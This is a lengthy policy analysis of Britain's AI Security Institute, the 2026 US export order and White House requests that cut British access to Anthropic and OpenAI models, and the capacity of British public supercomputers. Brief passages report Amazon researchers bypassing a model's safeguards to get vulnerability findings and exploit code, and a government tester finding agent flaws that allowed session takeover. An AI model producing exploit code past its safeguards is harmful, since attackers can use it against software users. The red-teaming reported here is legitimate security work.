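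Labs can choose testers other than the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does similar work for a government that the labs cannot safely ignore. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Private organisations such as Irregular also test frontier models. Replacing AISI's mixture of security expertise, custom-built tests and knowledge of particular models would probably take months, not years.

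Britain would also find it hard to threaten to stop testing, because it would lose more than the lab if AISI withdrew. The lab would lose some useful free advice, while ministers would lose their only independent view of the lab's unreleased models.

AISI can still put pressure on a lab by publishing what it finds. Its incident report of August 2026 embarrassed Anthropic, which responded with its own investigation, a review of its training and new rules for outside testers. Some of that was already under way, because Anthropic had disclosed its own incidents on 30 July, but an official report from a respected institute made the problem harder to play down. Publishing is risky, though, because a company embarrassed by a report also decides whether AISI sees its next model. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after the report. The timing alone doesn't show retaliation, and a reported request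 from the White House is at least as plausible an explanation, but AISI's staff have probably considered the possibility of retaliation.

Companies and governments seek AISI out, which is some evidence for the keystone argument. Microsoft began working with it on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. That month Australia, which was still setting up its own institute, agreed to share information and conduct joint research, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which helps other countries test models themselves but makes British testers easier to replace.

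Britain could have more bargaining power if it acted together with other countries. A lab can exclude one institute from testing its models with few consequences. It would find it harder to refuse a group of countries that had agreed to use the same tests and to warn their own public services against models that nobody had examined. Australia's agreement with Britain covers shared methods and research, but does not commit either country to joint action of this kind.

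## How the United States cut and restored British access in 2026

Until June 2026, developers appeared to decide for themselves whether to leave the AI Security Institute (AISI) out of a model's tests. That month the US Commerce Department issued a legal order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models, which affected customers most. In September, according to press reports, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The companies could refuse this request, although headlines have called both measures bans.

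The evidence also varies in quality. Companies and governments published some of it, and the rest comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of act | Access at stake | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Legal order | Customers, and testers still using the models | Documented |
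| 13–14 June | Downing Street asks for an exemption | Diplomatic request, refused | All British users | Reported |
| 30 June–1 July | Controls end and Fable 5 returns worldwide | Order withdrawn | Customers | Documented |
| August | Cabinet Office orders an assessment of losing frontier models | Internal British work | Customers and cyber defenders | Reported |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 for American organisations only | Company decision | Testers and customers | Launch documented; Washington's role suspected |
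| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | Request | Testers | Reported; an unnamed British official confirmed it |
| 12 October | Britain announces tests of the latest models | Request apparently withdrawn | Testers | Announcement documented; American reversal reported |

### The June order

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted members of Project Glasswing. Organisations in this programme use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix weaknesses in software. According to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, around 50 members had access.

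Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) both date Mythos 5 to 9 June. British customers had the new models for three days before losing them, so few services can have depended on them yet. ITPro later wrote that AISI had received Mythos 5 when it "first launched in April", but the April model was Mythos Preview.

The directive reached Anthropic at 5.21pm in Washington (10.21pm in London) on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees, so a British researcher in the San Francisco office could no longer use the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.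 Its older models kept working.

The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to identify flaws in software. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that many weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models and described the tests, so others could check the claim.

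AISI had helped to attack these safeguards in the weeks before the launch. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before release. If British testing gives Britain influence in Washington, a technical dispute about how well those safeguards worked was a good opportunity to use it. But the published accounts describe Anthropic, Amazon and American agencies settling the dispute, with CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, testing the old and new safeguards. AISI may have given advice in private, but nobody has claimed that it affected the outcome.

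### Why Anthropic had to obey

American export controls normally apply to goods and technology that leave the country, but they also cover "deemed exports", in which someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system and can require a licence for a particular product by writing to the company that makes it.

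According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order by citing "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to American national security. The phrase matches the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which a wilful breach can bring up to 20 years in prison, a risk few executives would take for foreign customers.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models. A re-export sends an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it to a new user within the same foreign country. Keeping a copy of Mythos 5 in a British data centre would therefore not have put it beyond American control.

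Anthropic's memorandum with Britain gave no protection against the cut, because it is voluntary and does not promise access to any model. A binding contract might have got Britain notice or compensation, but not access to the model.

Anthropic could have gone to court in the United States, as it had when the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". In that case, a federal judge found that the Pentagon's measures appeared designed to punish the company, Computer Weekly reported. This time Anthropic complied and negotiated. Britain had no part in the licensing decision and no obvious way to contest it.

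### An agreement between the two governments

Britain also had an agreement with the American government, the Technology Prosperity Deal, signed at Chequers on 18 September 2025. The White House published the text as a *Memorandum of Understanding*, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. On AI, the two governments intended to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI by working on standards, improving their understanding of the most advanced models and exchanging staff. They also intended to promote AI exports, including models, but did not promise each other access to any model.

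The deal is not legally binding, and cooperation under it takes place "within the framework of applicable national legislation", which includes export controls. Washington could therefore have issued the June order without breaking the deal, even if the deal had been in effect. The text becomes operative only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, and the American government had suspended the deal the previous December. It appears to be still on hold.

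The suspension may have deprived Britain of a useful channel. The two governments had planned a working group of ministers, due to meet within six months of the deal taking effect, where Britain could have asked for warning of restrictions on AI models. The group would not have bound Washington to anything, but it would have given ministers a regular meeting at which to raise the subject. In June they instead had to start with emergency lobbying.

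### The refused exemption

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to restore British access, according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). A source close to Donald Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". This claim rests on one anonymous source, but British access did not return until Washington lifted the controls for everybody.

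Baroness Beeban Kidron asked in the Lords whether relying on American companies in health, education and security had created a critical vulnerability. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that Britain would develop technologies "that no one else can do without". She was repeating Kendall's keystone argument a few days after Washington had cut off British customers with no visible concern for what Britain might withhold.

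Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU also lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI labs, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France that month. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive.

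### How access came back in July

To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised American officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments.

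Like the British memoranda, these promises are not a contract, but they are far more specific than Anthropic's agreement with Britain to "explore" opportunities. The US government obtained them within 18 days of showing that it could stop Anthropic's sales, though Anthropic had already been working with American testers for nearly two years.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 had returned a few days earlier, but only for American organisations that the US government approved on 26 June. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait while Anthropic and American officials discussed widening access. Britain therefore regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but not to Mythos 5, the version most useful to cyber defenders.

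AISI had access to Mythos 5 by 25 July at the latest, because it ran the model in the tests that went wrong that week. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing it only on 10 September. Britain therefore seems to have had priority over other foreign governments, although the American government still decided when each government got access.

### The August assessment

In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to frontier models would affect Britain. The business ministry had to estimate within weeks the economic damage if new models from OpenAI and Anthropic became unavailable, according to Fakti.bg's summary of the report, *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*. Officials also wanted to know the risk to cybersecurity. A government source told the Financial Times that losing access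 "even for a few weeks" would hurt the economy.

The order suggests that officials expected another cutoff like the one in June, and that ministers had celebrated the partnerships for more than a year without knowing how losing access would affect the country. They could learn little from the June cutoff because older Claude models and rival American models stayed available throughout. A longer restriction on every American lab would be much more disruptive.

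The government does not appear to have published the result. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since American negotiators could use a large figure to judge how much to ask for. Publishing a small figure would strengthen Britain's negotiating position, because it would show that ministers could manage with an older model for a few months and had less to fear from another order.

### Mythos 5.1

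Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, saying it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not had the model before release. This was a first for Anthropic, but Google had reportedly given AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* therefore goes too far in repeating the newspaper's description of Mythos 5.1 as the first major model that any developer had kept from the institute before launch.

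Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote an urgent letter asking for a reply by 15 September. In a letter published in September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reported. AISI's written statement is the best available evidence about the decision. It also makes retaliation for AISI's critical August report a less likely motive, since Anthropic had shut out every other organisation abroad too.

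It is less clear whether Anthropic acted at Washington's request. *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of the Financial Times story by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, says some Whitehall officials suspected an American request but had no confirmation. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times, and Bloomberg reported that it had not explained its decision to AISI. When reports of the White House request emerged later that month, some outlets treated the suspicion as confirmed. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing the model. That may be right, but no public account says when the White House first made the request.

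When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it said that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access to domestic and international partners. It had used almost the same phrase for Mythos 5 on 30 June, when American officials were approving who could have that model. So Anthropic probably let the U.S. government's preferences decide who got Mythos 5.1, whether or not anybody sent a specific request about AISI, especially since it had lost its newest product for 18 days in June.

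Another possible explanation is Anthropic's pause on outside cyber tests of unreleased models, which had ended only by 31 August, the day before the launch. The pause could explain a missed test at AISI, but it fits less well with the Financial Times' report that comparable American organisations did get access.

In the same weeks, however, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. Whatever American policy was then, it did not keep every unreleased model from British testers.

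### The White House request

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

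The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, GPT-6 Astra must have gone through an American review before AISI saw it, and the policy was for the United States to review models before Britain did. This sequence fits Trump's executive order of 2 June, which asked labs to submit powerful models voluntarily for 30 days before general release. RUSI describes the arrangement as giving the United States a preview before any other trusted partner.

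How much Britain loses by getting access after the United States depends on the timing. If American officials take 30 days and the lab then releases the model at once, AISI would get it at the same time as everyone else, too late to find faults that the developer could fix before launch. Such a delay would remove most of the value of pre-deployment testing without anyone formally excluding Britain. British defenders would also start patching later than American ones.

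AI labs have reasons to treat a US government request as an order. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners because Washington asked it to, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). RUSI argued that a company the government has labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse, and that officials can make a voluntary arrangement compulsory. The June order had just demonstrated that. AISI could not threaten labs with anything comparable.

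It is unclear which models AISI missed because of the request. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but Politico's report establishes only that the White House made the request. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

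The request was awkwardly timed for Andy Burnham, who had met Trump in New York on 22 September and used his visit to the United Nations to propose that AISI play a leading role in AI safety, with Britain as an "honest broker" between countries. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. British officials played down the request and said the two governments were working closely together.

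### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed course, and Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK". The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He said Britain had been working with the American government to "retain" access to models before release, and so avoided admitting that it had lost any.

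He named only Google's model, which the reported request had not covered, so the announcement did not by itself prove that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing. He predicted that AISI would be able to test the newest models, telling reporters he was "very confident." The reports do not mention any written terms, such as how early AISI will receive a model or whether American officials must finish their review first.

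Evidence of British access since then is stronger for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's. AISI's December results on GPT-6.2 Astra came from versions with the cyber safeguards switched off, which AISI could get only with OpenAI's help. The results do not show whether AISI had the model before its release.

Anthropic has relaxed its rules on customers. Its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, as it stood on 17 November, offers the newest Mythos model to vetted organisations through verification programmes, without the American-only limit that applied to Mythos 5.1 at launch. The page does not mention AISI, though product pages do not usually list outside testers. In September The Next Web suggested judging whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception by whether AISI received Anthropic's next frontier model before release. Ministers could settle this by saying whether AISI received Mythos 5.2 in time.

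### Did British influence bring access back?

Britain asked for an exemption, and the United States refused. Customers everywhere regained access to Fable 5 in July, once Anthropic had satisfied American officials, so the model's return is no evidence of British influence.

The October change is a better case because it concerned AISI in particular. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan. According to NDTV Profit, Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. The same Bloomberg report describes the outcome as "preferential access" for AISI. If Washington gave access to British testers but not to other countries' testers, something specific to Britain must have influenced the decision.

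AISI's skill is the most plausible explanation for why the United States restored British access. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in September that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If that is right, American officials learn more about dangerous models when AISI tests them too. Chatham House argued in July that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. AISI's skill gives Washington a self-interested reason to keep Britain involved, which is the closest the episode comes to supporting Kendall's doctrine.

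But there is no public account of an American official saying so, and the explanations of why the White House moved come from the British side. Nobody describes anything Washington stood to lose by refusing. Ministers were right to try a friendly summit, since one can change a decision. But persuasion works only while the other government feels friendly, so Britain would need leverage in a quarrel.

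Some models may also have reached AISI in October because American testers had finished reviewing them. Only 18 days separated Politico's report from Narayan's speech, and the White House had asked the labs to wait, not to exclude Britain permanently. Bloomberg, however, understood the change as a reversal of the rule that the White House must approve first. If AISI received even one model while American testers were still reviewing it, that would show that Washington had changed its rule for Britain.

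### Access at another government's discretion

Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, asked what happens when access to the best models depends on one country's leadership. She wrote that British companies building on American models would fall behind if such cuts became frequent. On this view, the October reversal changed little, because the White House can cut access again. Narayan acknowledged this in a remark about the "permanence of any outcome."

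Ciaran Martin, the former cyber security chief, warned in August that the United States could use its power over AI access as leverage. There is no evidence that it has demanded anything from Britain in exchange for access to models. But it has already tied the Technology Prosperity Deal to trade talks, and some Americans would like to link AI access to other issues too. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, wrote in September that Britain might get software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a complaint about its rules on online speech.

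Britain could still have some leverage. Governments make almost all such decisions at their own discretion, but they still avoid those that would do them too much harm. The June order also hurt the United States. Because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, American customers lost Fable 5 as well, and more than 80 cyber security leaders, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the order. Martin found this somewhat encouraging.

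This protection came from a technical gap that labs can close. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Anthropic already limits Mythos to organisations it has checked, so it could restore Mythos 5 to American members in June while foreign members waited. If a lab could sort all its users this way, Washington could cut off Britain without disrupting American users.

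Foreign customers bring in revenue, so a lab preparing to sell shares to the public has a strong reason to argue for keeping them. Testers never had that protection, because AISI pays nothing comparable and a lab can exclude it by not sending it a model. British testers' access therefore depends much more on goodwill than customers' access does, though ministers present testing as the country's great strength.

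Keegan McBride, of the Tony Blair Institute, concluded from Mythos 5.1 that a British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", and called the Financial Times report "just the start of what is to come". According to The Next Web's summary, he reasons that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of safety institutes could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If he is right, AISI's growing reputation could make American officials less willing to share models with it, the opposite of what the keystone argument predicts. October's reversal counts against the most pessimistic version of his view, but it is only one decision.

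Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory, because an institute that waits for companies to volunteer "has no teeth". Such a law in Britain might have forced Anthropic to explain itself over Mythos 5.1, but it could not have secured access to Mythos 5 in June, when Britain would have required Anthropic to hand over the model and the United States would have forbidden it. The company would probably have obeyed the United States and stopped offering the model in Britain.

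Advance warning would be a more modest request. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said that delegates at a July meeting in Seoul had called for earlier access to American government information before any similar action (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). A few days' notice would let a hospital or a bank move to another model, and would do Washington little harm unless it feared a rush to misuse the old one. On 12 June even Anthropic had less than 90 minutes' notice, according to a speaker in the House of Lords.

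## What Britain's public supercomputers can and cannot do

Four days before the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, Keir Starmer announced a strategy for "sovereign compute capability", according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* later called the episode "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event", arguing that anyone who rents AI from abroad can be cut off by someone else. The university runs Britain's fastest computer and wants to build a bigger one, so it gains from this argument. The argument is also only half right about June, because a British computer would have kept running but would not have had Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on it.

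### Isambard-AI

Britain's fastest computer, Isambard-AI, is housed in a few prefabricated units on a science park outside Bristol. Its size was determined more by the local electricity supply than by an estimate of what AI research needed. In July 2023 the government asked supercomputing centres whether they could house a large AI machine within 12 months. Bristol was already installing another computer on the site and had up to 5 megawatts of power available, according to *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024). The university proposed 3,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Officials asked for as many as the power supply could run, and two American companies, the builder HPE and the chip designer Nvidia, fitted 5,448.

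Peter Kyle switched on the full machine on 17 July 2025. The facility cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* (2025). McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected the total to pass £300 million over a working life of five or six years, mainly because of electricity.

Isambard-AI can do 21 billion billion calculations a second (21 exaflops) in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use. It is about a hundred times slower at the more precise arithmetic that scientific simulations need, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. The TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers on the more precise arithmetic, placed Isambard-AI 11th in the world in November 2025 and 15th a year later, as Salmon (2026) notes in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*. It fell in the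 ranking because other owners had built faster machines.

### Who gets to use it

Isambard-AI is part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national scheme that gives academics, public bodies and smaller companies free time on public supercomputers. The scheme measures time in GPU hours, each equal to one chip working for an hour. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three public routes for applying, and start-ups can apply separately through the Sovereign AI fund. The table's last column shows how long each award would occupy the entire machine.

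| Route | Intended users | GPU hours per project | Time on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Mainly newcomers to AI supercomputers | up to 10,000 | under 2 hours |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | up to 20,000 | under 4 hours |
| AI open access call | Researchers and developers in priority fields | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 9 hours to 11 days |
| Sovereign AI | Selected start-ups | up to 1 million | about 7.6 days |

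Each applicant to the open access call reviews up to five rival proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline is disqualified. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, then sorts the applications into three tiers and gives time to the top tier first. It can use partial random selection in the top two tiers until the hours run out. The 2026 call offered 8 million GPU hours, according to the UK government's *AI open access call*. That is about two months of the whole machine's time, enough for only five projects of the largest size.

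Companies also have to contribute their own money. Under Britain's subsidy rules, a small firm developing a product may count free computer time as at most 45 per cent of the project's cost. About three-quarters of Isambard-AI's time goes to academic research and a quarter to companies, mostly small and medium-sized ones, according to *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026).

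London Economics, a consultancy, evaluated AIRR's early work for the government and counted 414 projects at 43 universities. About two-fifths of users told it that access had led to new innovations, products or services. People who receive free computer time have reason to praise it, but the university figures at least show that the machines are widely used. A companion report's central estimate is that Britain's public spending on AI compute returns £6 for every £1 spent. Most of that return is still to come, so the estimate deserves less weight than the record of use.

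London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity during the period it studied, but that demand was starting to approach the limit. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, now runs at more than 90 per cent of capacity. In the fund's first three months, more than 200 start-ups asked for over 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would supply about 48 million if every chip ran without a break for a year, so the start-ups asked for about 17 months of the whole computer, though applicants who pay nothing for time presumably ask for more than they need. Ministers responded in June by doubling the start-ups' share. Because Isambard-AI is nearly full, the extra hours probably have to come from its other users or from the Cambridge machine.

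### Cambridge, and the machines to come

AIRR's other original computer was Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, with 1,024 GPUs from the American company Intel. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to increase the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold with chips from AMD, also an American company, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). The new machine, Zenith, officially opened in June. Cambridge University Hospitals describes it as Dawn's replacement, but other official pages list the two together.

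The government has promised an extra £1 billion to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, according to its *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Twenty computers like Isambard-AI would have about 109,000 chips. Anthropic can already use more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at a single data centre in Tennessee, Olson reports. If compute requirements grow as fast as Matt Clifford's plan assumed, Britain could keep its promise and still have about one-fiftieth as much public compute, relative to the frontier, as when it made the promise.

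The largest single addition is a £750 million national AI supercomputer, due in 2030. It is the centrepiece of the AI Hardware Plan, which Liz Kendall published on 8 June. The sums in the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) come to £1,118 million:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI supercomputer | £750 million |
| Venture fund for hardware companies | up to £150 million |
| Development and testing of new chips | £120 million |
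| Skills | £80 million |
| Research on hardware security | £18 million |

About two-thirds of the plan's money, £750 million, goes to one computer. Of that, £400 million is for specialised chips, beginning with £150 million for chips designed for inference (running a finished model rather than training one). The £150 million is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that may not yet be ready. Ministers hope British designers will win some of these orders, because a start-up with one large customer finds it easier to attract others.

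Such a machine should be better at serving models to users than at training a frontier model, which is probably the right choice for a country worried about losing access. But it will not help for the next three years. Edinburgh is also getting a separate national supercomputer, with a £750 million budget, that is not part of the plan. EPCC (2026), the Edinburgh centre in charge of it, expects to start the service in early 2028.

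Britain's future need for compute is much less certain. Technopolis, another consultancy working for the government, put current British demand at 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year and predicted 1.1 trillion by 2031, Salmon reports. Even the lower current figure would require 3.8 million chips running constantly, nearly 700 times as many as Isambard-AI has. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of advanced demand. If that were a share of hours, they would be supplying about 100 times what Isambard-AI can produce in a year. Either the 15 per cent measures something else or the total is far too high, and ministers would be unwise to plan a computer around that total.

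### What a million GPU hours buys

The largest Sovereign AI award gives a start-up one million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That equals 7.6 days of the whole 5,448-chip machine, though in practice the company would use a small part of it for months. At £300 million over five or six years, each GPU hour costs the state a little over £1, so the award is worth just over £1 million at cost price.

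Labs rarely publish how much compute they use to train a model, so a comparison has to start from their machines. If all chips are treated as equal, Anthropic's 220,000 chips in Tennessee would provide a million GPU hours in about four and a half hours. Training one model on half of those chips for 90 days would take about 238 million GPU hours, or 238 of the largest start-up awards. Isambard-AI would need five years to do the same work with no other users, and by then it would be due for retirement.

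An estimate based on the cost of a frontier model gives a similar result. The Tony Blair Institute puts the full cost in the billions of dollars, so £500 million for computing is a modest assumption. At Bristol's cost price, that would buy about 440 million GPU hours, or nine years of Isambard-AI. Both estimates depend on assumptions and could be several times too high or too low, but even then Bristol would not be a practical place to train a rival to Claude or GPT.

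"You can still build something that's good enough," Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, told Olson. A million GPU hours goes much further for a company adapting an existing open model or training a smaller one for a particular job.

### British soil and British control

Most of the AI computers in Britain are not public. Robert Trager and Amro Awad, the Oxford researchers who briefed MPs in July, estimated that Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent, or one-fortieth of what it hosts. The Oxford Martin School published the estimate without the calculation behind it. Any such estimate depends on how control is defined and on a guess at the world's total, since companies keep much of that secret. But the gap between the two figures is so wide that a moderate error in either would not change the conclusion.

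Counting computing hubs by location can mislead badly. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, another group of Oxford researchers found 132 hubs where cloud companies offer AI chips, with 27 in the European Union and 26 in the United States. Yet most of the world's AI compute is American. The count doesn't include how large each hub is or who owns it.

Awad attributes the missing control mainly to the control plane, the software a cloud company uses to check who a customer is, start and stop servers and assign chips to jobs. Suppose a London hospital rents GPUs in a London data centre from an American cloud company. Every time the hospital starts a server, it sends a request to the company's control plane. If the company closes the account, the staff cannot log in, even though the chips still have power and the hospital's data may still be in the building. The company can do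 this from outside Britain, and a British court order to reopen the account could conflict with an American order to keep it closed. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) lists cloud companies' terms of use, along with export controls and sanctions, as ways the United States could exercise this kind of power.

The university's own staff decide who can log in to Isambard-AI and what runs on it, so an American company could not end a British researcher's access by closing an account. The designers wanted software based on open source and open standards, which makes it harder for one supplier to lock the operators out.

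But American companies still supply almost everything inside these supercomputers. Nvidia, Intel and AMD designed the GPUs in the Bristol and Cambridge machines, and HPE and Dell supplied the systems. If Washington barred exports to Britain, the installed chips would probably go on working, but spare parts, some software updates and the next generation of chips would stop arriving. Britain would have months or years to adapt, compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic had in June. This advantage of owning a machine shrinks as the machine ages.

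Using British chips would reduce this dependence but not end it. In the Hardware Plan, ministers say they will keep working with global suppliers and will not try to reproduce every part of the supply chain. They also acknowledge that only a few places can make the most advanced chips, so a British designer would still need a foreign factory. Work on the plan has continued under Andy Burnham. In October, Kao Data (2026) announced that its site in Harlow, Essex, would host a laboratory where start-ups can test new hardware against commercial systems. The laboratory's first five clusters are due by early 2027 and use Nvidia and AMD chips.

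### What the machines support, and whether they give Britain a hold over the labs

Public supercomputers are most valuable to people the market would not serve. Oxford researchers are using Isambard-AI to develop AI for personalised cancer vaccines, and a team at Imperial College London is training a model on NHS data that might detect Alzheimer's disease from an early blood test. Others are training language models that cover Welsh, Gaelic and Cornish, which American labs have little commercial reason to prioritise. In a survey in May 2026, 87 per cent of Isambard-AI's users said they could not have done their work without the free access. McIntosh-Smith told Olson that charging would push out some socially valuable projects.

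The machines also support research on AI safety, which McIntosh-Smith and colleagues describe as a priority for AIRR because the government announced Isambard-AI in the run-up to the Bletchley summit. Researchers in Bristol are studying how to train secure AI agents and how easily someone can corrupt them. They can do this with open models or models they train themselves. Even with a larger AIRR, they could not copy Claude or GPT onto Isambard-AI to study their inner workings, because the labs do not share the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

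No lab needs AIRR's computers either. Even the first stage of Stargate UK, the project OpenAI paused, could have had 8,000 chips, more than Isambard-AI has. A lab with hundreds of thousands of chips elsewhere would not be hurt by losing access to Isambard-AI, so ministers cannot use that access as leverage. Britain also has little leverage over Nvidia, which could easily replace such a small customer.

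A public computer could still improve Britain's position by making the loss of an American model less disruptive. Cosine is using Isambard-AI to train a model, partly on British data, and plans to offer the model early next year to banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers. Olson describes how a bank could run it on its own servers and fall back on it if an American company withdrew. Several British finance and defence firms are helping to decide what the model should be able to do. If Cosine succeeds, those firms will have less to fear from another order like the one in June, even if the model is not near the frontier.

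Public services could use Isambard-AI in an emergency, but it has little spare capacity. Its user terms allow UKRI and the business ministry to pause projects for "urgent national requirements", so officials could free the machine to run an open model for hospitals or government departments. Researchers would lose their computing time, perhaps for weeks. The government has not said how many people the machine could serve.

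That number depends on efficiency as well as the number of chips. In December 2026 Doubleword, a British start-up, won a £2 million contract to help the government run leading AI models on computers in Britain, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*. Doubleword says it tripled efficiency in earlier work on Isambard-AI and wants to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. If it succeeds, the same budget would serve twice as many people, years before the new supercomputer is ready.

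## What the Sovereign AI fund buys

Doubleword was one of six start-ups that received free supercomputer time in April 2026 from Sovereign AI, the government unit that also buys shares in British AI companies. Computer time helps a company grow but does not stop it from later selling itself to a foreign buyer. Shareholders vote on such sales, so a government with enough shares could have a say, which Britain lacked when Google bought DeepMind. The stakes the fund has bought so far are almost certainly too small to give the government that influence.

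### From a recommendation to a venture fund

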